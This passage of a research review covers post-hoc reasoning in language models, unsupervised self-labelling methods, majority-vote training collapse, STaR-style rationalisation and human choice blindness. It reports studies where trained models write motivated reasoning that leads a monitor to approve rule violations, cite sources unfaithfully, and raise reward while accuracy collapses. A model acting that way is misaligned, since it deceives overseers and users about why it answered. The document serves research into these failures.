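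They also tried the method on one model trained to reason at length. The probe had some success, but changing the model's internal state rarely changed its answer. They still expect such models to reason post-hoc, since working out an answer from scratch would be wasteful when the model is already confident of it. If a model makes a mistake halfway through its reasoning, returning to a confident first answer may be better than continuing from the mistake. But if the first answer is wrong, returning to it would produce a rationalisation.

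### Where in the reasoning the answer settles

An answer can also become fixed partway through the reasoning. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut the reasoning of three open models after every sentence, forced an answer each time, and recorded the model's confidence. The models were gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. The problems came from mathematics, logic and graduate-level science. The *commitment boundary* is the sentence after which confidence rises the most:

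i* = argmax over i of (pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁)

where pᵢ is the confidence after i sentences.

Confidence tended to rise suddenly rather than gradually. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, and the boundary came after 43–68% of the text, depending on the set of problems. In the Gemma model, the boundary often came after only 13–23%. The researchers call the text after the boundary *epiphenomenal*, meaning it accompanies the answer without affecting it.

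These experiments did not show that the model's answers were fixed before its reasoning. They included only cases where the model did not get the right answer without reasoning, and where reasoning raised its confidence in that answer by at least 0.5. The early part of the reasoning therefore made a large difference in every case. In many cases, the model was confident in one or more other answers before it reached its final one.

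The researchers then changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the answer stayed the same 61% of the time, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of those after it. When they changed half the numbers, the figures were 27% and 72%.

This comparison is somewhat biased towards their conclusion. In the first condition they also deleted everything after the boundary, so the model had no later steps in which it might have repaired the damage. In the second condition, changing half the later numbers altered the answer 28% of the time, so the model was still using that text to some extent.

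The later steps may also be checks. Suppose a model checks its work in 20 problems and finds one mistake. Deleting the checks would change nothing in the other 19, but checking would still be worthwhile. The method understates the usefulness of such checks because the researchers locate the boundary afterwards, at the largest rise in confidence. A late check that overturns a wrong answer will often become the boundary, so the text after it consists mostly of checks that found nothing to correct.

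Scalena and colleagues warn against concluding that the later text is useless. It might adjust the model's confidence or help with follow-up questions, neither of which they measured. They also trained a probe to detect the boundary from the model's internal state, so that the model could stop writing there. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, one setting kept 98% of the accuracy of full reasoning and cut the text by 26%. On logic puzzles, accuracy fell from 97% to 86%. The probe sometimes fired too early, so this drop doesn't measure how much the text after the boundary contributed to accuracy.

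In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) had earlier studied two larger open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They compared what a probe could read from the model's internal state with what another model could infer from the written reasoning. They called the reasoning performative if the probe could predict the answer long before the other model could.

The reasoning was much more performative on easy questions. They measured the gap between how fast the two kinds of prediction improved as the text got longer, where zero means they improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux, where most questions require recall, and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, which has hard science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 on MMLU-Redux and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond. On MMLU-Redux, the probe could also predict the answers of the full DeepSeek-R1 much earlier than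 those of its smallest version. Like the results from 2023, this suggests that models reason after the fact more when they need the reasoning less.

The two studies differ on what most affects the position of the boundary. Scalena and colleagues found that it depended more on model family than on task difficulty. They had removed the questions that the models could answer without reasoning, which may explain part of the difference.

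They also found that models often wrote as if they were reconsidering after the answer had settled. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost only in responses where the internal state showed large changes in the expected answer, but they could not consistently show that the two happened at the same moment. Expressions of doubt are therefore some evidence of whether a question was hard for the model, but weaker evidence of whether the model might still change its answer.

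*Drop the Act* (2026) proposes training models not to write steps after the answer has settled. This would make the reasoning shorter and closer to what produced the answer. But if the training doesn't distinguish empty steps from checks that found no error, it could teach models to check less.

### Whether training makes rationalisation more common

The clearest evidence of an increase comes from an experiment that deliberately set a model's training against its instructions. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model, to behave in a particular way, without rewarding or penalising the quality of its reasoning. In one setting, they rewarded it for recommending a smaller payment now over a larger one later. They then gave it written principles that called for the opposite behaviour and asked it to reason about how to follow them.

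The models followed the principles less as training went on. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated their reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated), and the ratings rose in all five settings. One model had instructions to favour long-term benefit but recommended the immediate payment, on the grounds that it might not need the money in a year. One of the researchers rated 50 examples by hand and matched Gemini's score exactly in 27 and to within one point in 46.

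Motivated reasoning scores may have risen partly because the model disobeyed its principles more often. A model that follows its principles has no violation to justify, and Howe and Carroll note that genuine reasoning declined closely in step with obedience. So the model may have been just as likely to rationalise a violation at the start, but committed fewer of them. In four of the settings, the main test also asked the model which answer it thought was correct before it went through the principles, which encourages it to defend that answer. Without this request, motivated reasoning usually still rose, but less smoothly. The researchers ran each experiment once, with about 60 test questions per setting.

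The reasoning often misled a small monitor, an untrained copy of Llama 3 8B. The monitor identified a violation when given only the answer, but approved the same answer when also given the reasoning. This happened more often as training progressed. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made the same mistake in at most 2 of 60 cases. Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning because the text could accurately report a biased process, so on their view making reasoning faithful would not make it impartial.

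Findings conflict on whether ordinary training on correct answers makes reasoning less faithful. Han and colleagues compared models within the same family and found that adding reinforcement learning after training on written examples can reduce faithfulness, even when accuracy does not fall. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, also found a general decline in faithfulness. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports that rewarding only correct answers made unfaithful steps more common in small reasoning models. But *FaithRL* (2026) found that standard methods did not meaningfully change the share of steps supported by the available evidence.

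Part of the conflict comes from the word "faithful", which can mean that a step is well supported by evidence or that it affects the answer. A step can meet either condition without meeting the other. None of these four measures directly counts how often a model settles on an answer first and then writes reasons for it.

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found that training often made the reasoning more informative. They gave hints to two small models and had another model judge from the reasoning whether a hint had affected the answer. Their score multiplies the judge's success rate on affected cases by its success rate on unaffected ones. In the first 300 training steps, the score rose by between 0.06 and 0.17 on average, depending on the training data. Over the next 500 steps, it changed by between −0.04 and 0.09.

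Xiong and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to less varied outputs and more attention to the question. It did not come from answers depending more on the reasoning, and higher scores often went with less attention from the answer to the reasoning. So training can make the reasoning a better guide to the answer without giving it more influence over the answer, and a rise in this score is not evidence of less post-hoc reasoning.

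The examples a model learns from before reinforcement learning may matter as well. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) describes chess models that first learned either the best single move in a position or a sequence of good moves. After reinforcement learning, the models that had learned sequences mostly still reasoned faithfully. The model that had learned single moves played better than before, but often chose moves unconnected to its reasoning. The study suggests that this model may have been rationalising a move it had already chosen. But a rationalisation would normally support the move, so text unconnected to it looks more like reasoning the model ignored.

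Models show some rationalisation before reinforcement learning, when they haven't yet been rewarded for their answers. In the experiment with opposite questions, Llama 3.1 70B, which had learned only to predict text, gave unfaithful answers to 3.25% of pairs. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a later model trained as an assistant, did so for 2.09%. Because the models are different versions, comparing them gives only a rough idea of the effect of training.

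Redwood Research observed motivated reasoning in AI agents' accounts of their own work but gave no rate for it. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) measured a narrower form. A model that searches for documents can write its answer first and then cite a passage that looks close enough but played no part in the answer. The study compared a model trained to follow instructions with three search agents made by training that model further with rewards for correct answers. On questions based on Wikipedia, about one citation in seven was unfaithful. Two of the agents cited unfaithfully about as often as the original model, and the third did so slightly more often.

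## Models trained on agreement with their own answers

Rewarding a model for agreement between one reasoning text and its answer can make the model worse. But some models have improved a great deal by making their answers to many different questions fit together, without being told which answers were right. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) reports the strongest results of this kind. Its method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), has a language model label its own training data.

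### Labels that predict one another

The model has to label each claim in a list "true" or "false". A claim might be that a solution to a school maths problem is correct, or that one reply to a user is more helpful and harmless than another. The model has learned only to predict text, and it gets no examples with correct labels.

ICM scores a whole set of labels at once. It hides one label, shows the model all the other labelled claims, and records how probable the model finds the hidden label. Repeating this for every label gives the set's *mutual predictability*:

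P(D) = Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims)

where D is the labelled set and yᵢ is the label on claim xᵢ. The full score is

U(D) = αP(D) − I(D)

where I(D) counts contradictions between labels and α sets the balance between the two parts. The rules for contradictions are simple. Two different answers to the same maths problem can't both be true, and reply A can't be better than reply B while B is better than A. Without such rules, a model could make every label easy to predict by labelling everything "true".

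Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, hacking a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. Labelling the claims that favour honesty and correct code "true" and the other two "false" breaks no rule, and the opposite labelling doesn't either. The first labelling scores higher because the model already associates honesty and correct code with harmlessness.

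A thousand claims have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings, so the method searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. It picks another claim, usually an unlabelled one that shares a rule with a labelled claim. It can also return to a claim it has already labelled.
3. It gives this claim the label that the model finds most probable in view of the others.
4. If two labels now contradict each other, it tries the consistent ways of labelling that pair and keeps the one with the highest score.
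5. It keeps the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, it keeps the change with a probability that is smaller for larger falls and shrinks as the search goes on.

It is mainly the fourth step that prevents contradictions. With α at its usual starting value of 50, making one label twice as probable adds about 35 points to the score, while a contradiction subtracts only one or two. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score without this step left many contradictions.

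When the search ends, the researchers train the model on the labels or show them to it as examples. In this basic version, the model's weights stay fixed during the search while the labels change to fit the model and one another.

### How close it came to correct labels

The table compares models trained on their own labels with models trained on labels from elsewhere. The second task uses TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

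| Task in Wen and colleagues | Own labels | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct) | 75.1% |
| Recognising true answers | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct) | 81.9% |
| Choosing the better reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (human) | 65.2% |
| Guessing which blogger is male | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct) | 77.0% |

Before training, the models scored 48%, 60% and 50% on the first three tasks, where guessing would score about 50%. Wen and colleagues at first thought the results were too good to be true. They repeated the search using a file with all the labels removed, and one of them replicated the findings on a different model with separate code.

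On the blog task, human annotators were right only about 60% of the time, so the model's own labels were better. The win over human labels on the third task means less because those labels came from one annotator per item, while the test answers came from a majority vote of four.

To test whether the models simply tolerated wrong labels, the researchers randomly flipped some correct labels until the set was only as accurate as the model's own labels. Models did worse with the flipped set, so the mistakes in the self-made labels were less harmful than random ones. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) reports the same pattern for survey opinions. With ICM's labels as examples, a model predicted the answers in one international survey 71.7% of the time, compared with 71.2% with correct labels. Labels that were as accurate as ICM's but less coherent led to worse predictions.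 The benefit varied by country: predictions improved substantially for Turkey and Jordan, did not improve significantly for Nigeria or Russia, and got worse for Brazil. Perhaps the model had less accurate information about opinion in those last three countries, which agreement among its own guesses could not correct.

Wen and colleagues also tried ICM on a commercial-scale model. The unlabelled data were 5,000 pairs of replies, which together were too long to fit in one prompt, so they divided the pairs into groups. For each group, they trained a copy of the model on the other groups and had it relabel that one. They used the labels to train a reward model, and used the reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average the assistant scored as well as one trained with human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. The scores came from another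 of Anthropic's reward models, not directly from people.

When both used 5,000 pairs, the Claude 4 Sonnet reward model trained with human labels was more accurate on average than the one trained with ICM. On two difficult test sets, most reward models did little better than chance, but the one trained with human labels reached 66% accuracy.

ICM fails when the intended answer depends on something the model has no reason to consider. The researchers built a set of paired poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. People still have to choose a question that the model understands the way they do, and check that it does.

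### Coherence as the probability of a whole set of answers

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, try to explain why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as

log₂ p(a₁) + log₂ p(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ p(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

where each answer's probability depends on the answers before it. The sum is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set. With the sign reversed, it is roughly the number of bits needed to write the set down for a reader who has the model, so a coherent set is one with a short description. The order of the questions should not matter. This is exactly true for an ideal Bayesian reasoner but only approximately true for a language model.

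To find coherent sets, Qiu and colleagues use *Gibbs sampling*. The model repeatedly picks a question, discards its answer, and draws a new one given all its other current answers. In the long run, the probability of reaching each set is proportional to 2^(β × the set's coherence). A larger β concentrates the draws on the most coherent sets, but the process may then take a very long time to reach them.

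Qiu and colleagues describe debate as a case of this procedure with only two questions: why a claim is right, and why it is wrong. Each debater rewrites its argument in view of the other's. If they take turns, this is Gibbs sampling. Qiu and colleagues say the result also holds when both rewrite at once, but that seems to be a mistake. Each debater is then responding to the opponent's previous argument, so the two new arguments may not fit each other, and even if they did, that wouldn't show which side is right.

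In simple *bootstrapping*, the model answers questions in sequence, using its earlier answers as examples. When β is 1, this amounts to drawing a whole set of answers with the probability the model already gives it. Qiu and colleagues prove, under an assumption that limits how much the answers depend on one another, that the match stays close when β is near 1. But draws at β = 1 don't favour the most coherent set any more than the model already does, so this covers only the mildest form of coherence optimisation. ICM instead predicts each answer from all the others, not only the earlier ones.

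Their first theorem assumes that correct answers are available for N randomly chosen questions. With probability 1 − δ, the gap between a set's accuracy on those questions and its accuracy on all questions is at most

√[(−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

where χ is the set's coherence. With 10,000 labelled questions and 95% confidence, the gap for a set that takes 100 bits to describe is at most about 10 percentage points. For a set that takes 1,000 bits, it is about 32. There are fewer sets with short descriptions, so it is less likely that one of them fits the labelled questions by luck. Without labelled questions, the formula guarantees nothing.

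Qiu and colleagues' second theorem is that, among methods that penalise long descriptions, the best guarantee against very bad outcomes comes from measuring coherence with the model whose predictions are closest to the process that generates the true answers. They take a pretrained language model to be the best one available. They caution that a better worst-case guarantee need not mean better typical performance, and they have not compared coherence with other penalties in practice. The claim that coherence can work by itself, because pretraining has already supplied the labelled examples, remains a conjecture.

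In the main experiment, a Llama model with one billion parameters answered 100 school maths problems and then revised its answers over 40 rounds. In the best setting, its average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. On 200 separate problems, it rose from roughly 30% to 40%. Meta reports 44.4% for the same model under different conditions, so the procedure may have recovered an ability that the original prompt did not bring out. The researchers had to draw half of the new answers from the initial prompt, because revising based only on the current answers sometimes made the model collapse into a narrow range of responses.

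Another experiment suggests that checking agreement across answers can expose errors that a judge misses in a single answer. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions, and solutions meant to be wrong but convincing, to groups of about five related maths problems. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters assigned a higher probability to the deceptive solutions than to the honest ones when it scored each solution alone. But the honest solutions raised one another's probability more than the deceptive ones did. GPT-5 produced these errors on request, so the same test might not catch a model that had learned to deceive consistently.

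### A true set and a false set

Take the earlier question about the coat, whose price rises and then falls by 20%, and add one about a savings fund that falls and then rises by 20%. Both end 4% lower, so answering "the same" twice is wrong but perfectly consistent. Suppose two models give these probabilities to the possible pairs of answers:

| Coat | Fund | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Lower | 0.40 | 0.30 |
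| Lower | Same | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Same | Lower | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Same | Same | 0.30 | 0.40 |

If each model gives its more probable answer to each question separately, both answer "same" for the coat and "lower" for the fund, and each gets one right. If they choose the most probable pair instead, A corrects its mistake and gets both right, while B changes its correct answer and gets both wrong. ICM's mutual predictability leads to the same choices. Both models have become more consistent by following the same procedure, but nothing inside either model indicates whether it has improved.

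So training a model to agree with its own answers helps only if the model gives the true answers, taken together, a higher probability than any false set. Qiu and colleagues state a weaker condition, that the truth must be more coherent than an average set drawn from the model. Model B meets this weaker condition, since the true pair takes 1.74 bits to describe and the average is 1.77. But training still favors the false pair, which takes only 1.32 bits.

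They argue that most falsehoods that are consistent, such as conspiracy theories, conflict with what a model has read and therefore have low coherence. The 90.9% on TruthfulQA supports this, since its questions concern mistakes that people often repeat. But a set of false answers can also score higher because it is more predictable. Suppose a model expects a series of yes-or-no answers to come from one of two kinds of writer. A careful writer, with a prior probability of 99%, gives the right answer 90% of the time. A dogmatic writer, with a prior probability of 1%, gives the wrong answer 99% of the time. For one question, the right answer is far more probable. For 49 questions or more, the single most probable set has every answer wrong, because 0.01 × 0.99⁴⁹ is larger than 0.99 × 0.9⁴⁹. ICM's score is higher for the all-wrong set from only four questions, because it scores each label given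 the others, which by then identify the writer, and never counts how improbable that writer was to begin with.

One of Qiu and colleagues' experiments shows a similar effect on style. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered twelve science questions and four emotional ones, then rewrote its answers over 2,048 rounds. The science answers moved towards the style of the emotional ones. An answer about photosynthesis included the phrase "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The researchers call the example lightly cherry-picked because two other set-ups gave less consistent results. They did not measure whether the answers were correct. They recommend stopping early, limiting the number of questions, or using a smaller β.

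*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) warns that truth may stand out less to a model than what people believe, a text's political leaning or its sentiment. A method that looks for consistent labels could then find one of these instead. It could also give confident labels to questions that are beyond the model's ability. The paper suggests finding several consistent ways of labelling the data and combining them, in the hope that one tracks truth. It also suggests using easy questions with known answers to rule out the wrong ways of labelling.

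### Training on the majority answer

In *test-time reinforcement learning*, a model answers each question many times, takes its most common answer as correct, and gets a reward for every output that matches it. Each update treats the majority answer as fixed, but the next majority comes from the updated model. This resembles the forecaster that kept adjusting to the bank's latest chance of failure, but here every unanimous answer is a fixed point, right or wrong.

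Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on each of 60 questions and 30% of the time on each of another 40, where it otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. Its overall accuracy is 54%. If training makes it always give its most common answer to each question, without affecting its answers to other questions, accuracy rises to 60% and then stops improving. The model now gives the same wrong answer every time to each of the 40 questions it used to get right 30% of the time.

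In practice, questions affect one another because they share the model's weights. Wilson (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that with groups of questions of the usual size, a question's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. Wrong labels therefore do lasting harm only if they push the weights in a common direction. Otherwise, their effects largely cancel as the number of questions grows, even when many labels are wrong. In five models, Wilson found that the errors were as unrelated as those from random rewards, and that the average update from majority answers pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the update from correct ones. Training with correct answers still gave better final results, because the match holds only for each step and small differences can add up.

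Majority training works when correct answers to different questions have more in common than the mistakes do. This is close to the condition in the coat and fund example.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes how majority training led the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base to answer "1" to nearly every question, although "1" was correct for only about 2.4% of them. A common wrong answer had become the label, so training made it more common. The model's average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%.

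Most of a model's majority answers can also be wrong when training starts. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that almost none of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's majority answers were correct on AIME 2025, which is far too hard for the model. During training, the share of outputs giving the most common answer rose to nearly 100%, and accuracy fell to zero.

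### Attempts to prevent the collapse

Sampling more answers per question makes the labels less noisy, and the same study found that training was steadier with 64 answers than with 16. But more samples can't correct the label when the model's most common answer is wrong. If a model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 30% of the time, and scattered answers otherwise, the wrong answer will outnumber the right one about two times in three with 16 samples and about five times in six with 64.

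Weak majorities cause a separate problem under GRPO, a training method that rescales rewards within each group of answers. If a fraction f of the answers match the label, each of them gets an adjusted reward of √[(1 − f)/f]. This is 3 when only 10% match and one third when 90% do, so the least reliable labels have the strongest effect on each matching answer. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding the most common answer only when it has a large share and a clear lead. When no answer qualifies, training relies on labels that mark answers as wrong. This rule would help when guesses are scattered, but a model that answers "1" almost every time would easily meet both conditions.

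*Don't Peek at the Answer* keeps the majority reward but puts a stop-gradient on the final answer, so the reward directly changes only the probability of the words in the reasoning. The earlier remedy put the stop-gradient on the reasoning instead, but here the danger is that the model learns to write the popular answer regardless of what it has worked out. Accuracy stayed close to the trend seen when training used correct answers. The protection may not be complete, since the reward can still favour reasoning that leads to a popular wrong answer, and the reasoning and the answer share weights.

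Other remedies restore an outside check. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the majority answer is wrong much more often on harder problems, and proposes giving more weight to answers that a tool verifies. A correct minority answer can then win, provided the tool can verify it.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) identifies wrong labels as the main cause of collapse and considers which ones to correct when only a limited number can be corrected. In a preliminary test of different selection strategies, training avoided collapse only when the researchers chose the wrong labels whose correction would most change the rewards. Calculating that change exactly requires the correct answer, so in ordinary use a developer would have to estimate the change before deciding which correct answers to obtain.

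## Working out reasons from an answer already chosen

A student who can't solve a textbook problem may look up the answer at the back and then work out how to reach it. She changes her reasoning to fit the answer, which lowered accuracy in the coat example. Here it can help her, because the answer is correct and she did not know it.

### Learning from an answer key

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, trained a language model in much the same way. STaR stands for Self-Taught Reasoner. The researchers had thousands of questions with correct answers but only about ten examples of written reasoning. They repeated this procedure:

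1. Show the model the examples and have it reason through every training question.
2. Keep the reasoning wherever the answer is right.
3. Where the answer is wrong, add the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and ask for new reasoning. Keep this if it ends in the correct answer.
4. Delete the hints and train the original model on everything kept, as if it had found all the reasoning unaided.
5. Start again with the newly trained model.

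They call the third step "rationalization". Without it, a question that the model keeps getting wrong contributes nothing to training, so progress eventually stops. One of their prompts includes a question about where you put your grapes just before checking out, with "grocery cart" marked as correct. The reasoning after it is that the answer should be a place where people put groceries before paying, and a cart fits best.

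The table gives the accuracy of GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, on everyday multiple-choice questions (CommonsenseQA) and school maths problems (GSM8K).

| Training in Zelikman and colleagues | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only, no reasoning | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

These scores are now mainly of historical interest, but they give some idea of what the hints contributed. On CommonsenseQA, the hints brought GPT-J almost level with a version of GPT-3 thirty times its size that was trained only on answers. On GSM8K, the difference is about eight test questions. Hints supplied reasoning for only 0.5% of the training problems, and the version with hints also had ten more rounds of training, so it is hard to conclude anything from the difference.

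Hints made the most visible difference in adding long numbers. They let the model learn several lengths at once, whereas without them it generally had to become good at adding numbers of one length before it made progress on the next. With hints, its accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round.

STaR checks only whether the reasoning ends in the right answer. On a question with five options, a guess passes this check one time in five, and on a yes-or-no question half the time. Zelikman and colleagues found many poor explanations on tasks where a lucky guess was likely, and they did not solve the problem of filtering these out. A hint weakens the check further because the model can copy the answer from the prompt. On CommonsenseQA, the model sometimes merely claimed that the question implied the answer.

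Even without a hint, a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. This happened more often when the researchers drew more varied attempts at each question. Training on these attempts made the model worse, and its written working for sums became meaningless.

Zelikman and colleagues asked 20 people to rank explanations by how well they justified the answer. The participants were 30% more likely to rank STaR's explanations above those the model wrote before training than the reverse. But they also preferred STaR's explanations to ones written by people, which the researchers took as a sign that good explanations are hard to get from people, not that the model reasons at a human level. Such rankings measure how convincing an explanation is.

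### Weighting reasoning by how well it explains the answer

A known answer can also guide training without a hint. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the model wrote a particular piece of reasoning, given that it reached a particular answer:

p(reasoning | question, answer) = p(reasoning | question) × p(answer | question, reasoning) / p(answer | question)

Reasoning scores well here if the model was likely to write it anyway and it makes the answer likely. In the coat example, 18 of the 20 outputs that answer "cheaper" contain sound reasoning, so the formula gives sound reasoning a probability of 90% given that answer. Training the model on only those outputs would teach it to reason soundly more often.

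Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, built a training method on this formula. A latent variable is a quantity that affects the data but does not appear in it. Here it is the reasoning, because the training set contains only questions and answers. The method tries to raise the probability of the correct answer, averaged over all the reasoning the model might write:

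log p(answer | question) = log Σ p(reasoning | question) × p(answer | question, reasoning)

If the end of the reasoning determines the answer, the gradient of this quantity is the average of ∇ log p(reasoning | question) over the distribution that Bayes' rule gives. There are too many possible pieces of reasoning to list, so the method stores one for each question. The first may come from a prompt with a hint. In each round, the model writes new reasoning without a hint, which replaces the stored reasoning if it leads to the correct answer. Training then makes the stored reasoning more likely, so the model's unaided reasoning gradually replaces the hinted reasoning. A refinement also makes new reasoning less likely when it leads to a wrong answer.

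Using the logarithm makes the method less likely to neglect hard questions. STaR roughly maximises the probability of a right answer rather than its logarithm, so a question the model gets right 1% of the time has about a fiftieth of the influence of one it gets right half the time, other things being equal. The logarithm removes this difference.

Phan and colleagues tested the method on Google's PaLM 2. They left the model's weights unchanged and trained a set of numbers placed before each question. In rejection sampling, the simplest alternative, the model attempts each question several times without hints and learns from the attempts that reach the right answer.

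| Training in Phan and colleagues | 27 varied reasoning tasks | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 70.4% | 19.4% |
| STaR | 62.0% | 53.5% |
| Rejection sampling | 64.6% | 77.9% |
| Their method, with the refinement | 72.8% | 74.7% |

Phan and colleagues claim in their discussion that the method outperformed rejection sampling on both sets, but by these figures rejection sampling did better on GSM8K. STaR did worse than training on answers alone on the 27 tasks, most of which had only 150 training questions. They suspect that the model memorised one piece of reasoning for each question and kept repeating it. They sometimes saw right answers with wrong reasons, but this did not seem to prevent improvement on most tasks. They did not formally assess the quality of the reasoning.

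Later work has kept the part of STaR that needs no hints. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) builds on STaR's loop of writing reasoning, discarding any that leads to a wrong answer, and training on the rest. Zelikman and colleagues showed that this loop approximates policy gradient training with a reward of 1 for a right answer, the kind of outcome reward developers now commonly use. They also suggested using a model's most common answer when there is no answer key, as test-time reinforcement learning now does.

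### The same step with a wrong answer

Bayes' rule applies even when the answer is false. Suppose the answer key wrongly lists "the same" for the coat. The model gives that answer in 80 of 100 outputs, and 38 of those contain unsound reasoning. Learning from these 80 outputs would raise the share of unsound reasoning from 40% to 47.5%. The rise is small only because this model so often answers "the same" after sound reasoning. If its answers always followed from its reasoning, the wrong key would select only arguments that the two price changes cancel out.

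Real answer keys contain doubtful entries. Zelikman and colleagues quote a CommonsenseQA question about Billy, who bought coffee and waited for his wife to arrive from France. The options for where he was include an airport and a train station, and the key lists the train station. A model given that answer as a hint has to find some reason to prefer the station, and is then trained on that reason.

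A model that is given the correct answer may still write reasoning that has nothing to do with it. Phan and colleagues also tried training a second model, which saw the correct answer, to write reasoning for the first to learn from. With some settings, the second model wrote almost exactly what a model without the answer would have written, mistakes included, and then pasted in the correct answer at the end instead of learning to reason backwards from it. The two models' predictions differed by 0.61 nats (a unit of information) over all the text before the final answer and by 42.5 nats in the final answer section.

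A similar problem arises when researchers use language models to explain why people made their choices. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues that a model given someone's choice can write plausible reasons for it without identifying what led to it. One test Wang suggests is to replace the real choice with a different one and have the model explain that instead. If it explains the false choice equally well, its explanations are poor evidence of why the person made the real one.

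### Explaining a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, had already tried this swap on people. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked the participant to explain the choice.

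Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps at once, or 13%. The total is at most 26% if it includes cases where participants said only afterwards that they had noticed something. Even people who had unlimited time and saw clearly different faces noticed no more than 27% of the swaps at once. The researchers call this failure to notice *choice blindness*.

Most participants who missed a swap then explained a choice they had not made. Some praised a feature that only the rejected woman had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice. Raters who did not know which photographs had been swapped found no difference between the explanations for real and false choices in how emotional, specific or certain they were.

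Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people usually invent reasons for their real choices as well. The result is compatible with this but does not establish it. Accurate and invented reports can be equally detailed and confident, so similar ratings do not show that both kinds were produced the same way.

Invented reasons may affect later choices. *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) reports a later experiment in which 40 participants chose from the same pairs of faces twice. They picked the same face as before in 93.3% of ordinary pairs, but in only 56.6% of pairs where the faces had been swapped. When they had not noticed the swap, the figure was 43.8%, so they more often chose the face they had originally turned down.

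The swap also avoids a flaw in older research on whether choosing something makes people like it more. Those experiments typically compared ratings of the same objects before and after a choice. But a choice also reveals a preference that the first rating may have measured badly, so the second rating will tend to move towards that preference even if choosing changes nothing. Chen and Risen showed this in 2010 by collecting both ratings before the choice and finding the same movement. *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* describes how their criticism cast doubt on decades of experiments. In the swapped pairs, preferences moved towards the face that people had rejected, which this flaw cannot explain.

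Every participant in the 2013 experiment explained their supposed choices, so it can't separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of believing that one has chosen. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) separated the two in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. They asked 140 people how far they agreed with 12 political statements, such as whether the Swedish state should take over schools from local councils. Participants then reviewed four of their answers on a tablet, which had secretly moved two of them to the opposite side of the scale. Half the participants only had to state the position on the screen, and the other half also had to explain it.

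Participants corrected about half of the altered answers. Attitudes in both groups shifted towards the false answers and were still different a week later. The shift was considerably larger among participants who had given reasons. A second experiment with 232 people produced the same result.

Because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, having to explain the answer probably caused the larger shift. It is less clear how much of the shift came from the reasons themselves. Explaining an opinion also means spending longer on it, and Strandberg and colleagues cite earlier work in which thinking about something for longer was enough to make attitudes more extreme. They also cite a study of faces in which the effect had disappeared after a week, so such changes do not always last.

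### Why adopting invented reasons might be useful

Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, asks why people would have evolved to invent reasons for their actions and then believe them. In rational action, a person uses her beliefs and desires to work out what to do. In rationalisation, she acts first, then works out which beliefs and desires would have made the act sensible, and often adopts them.

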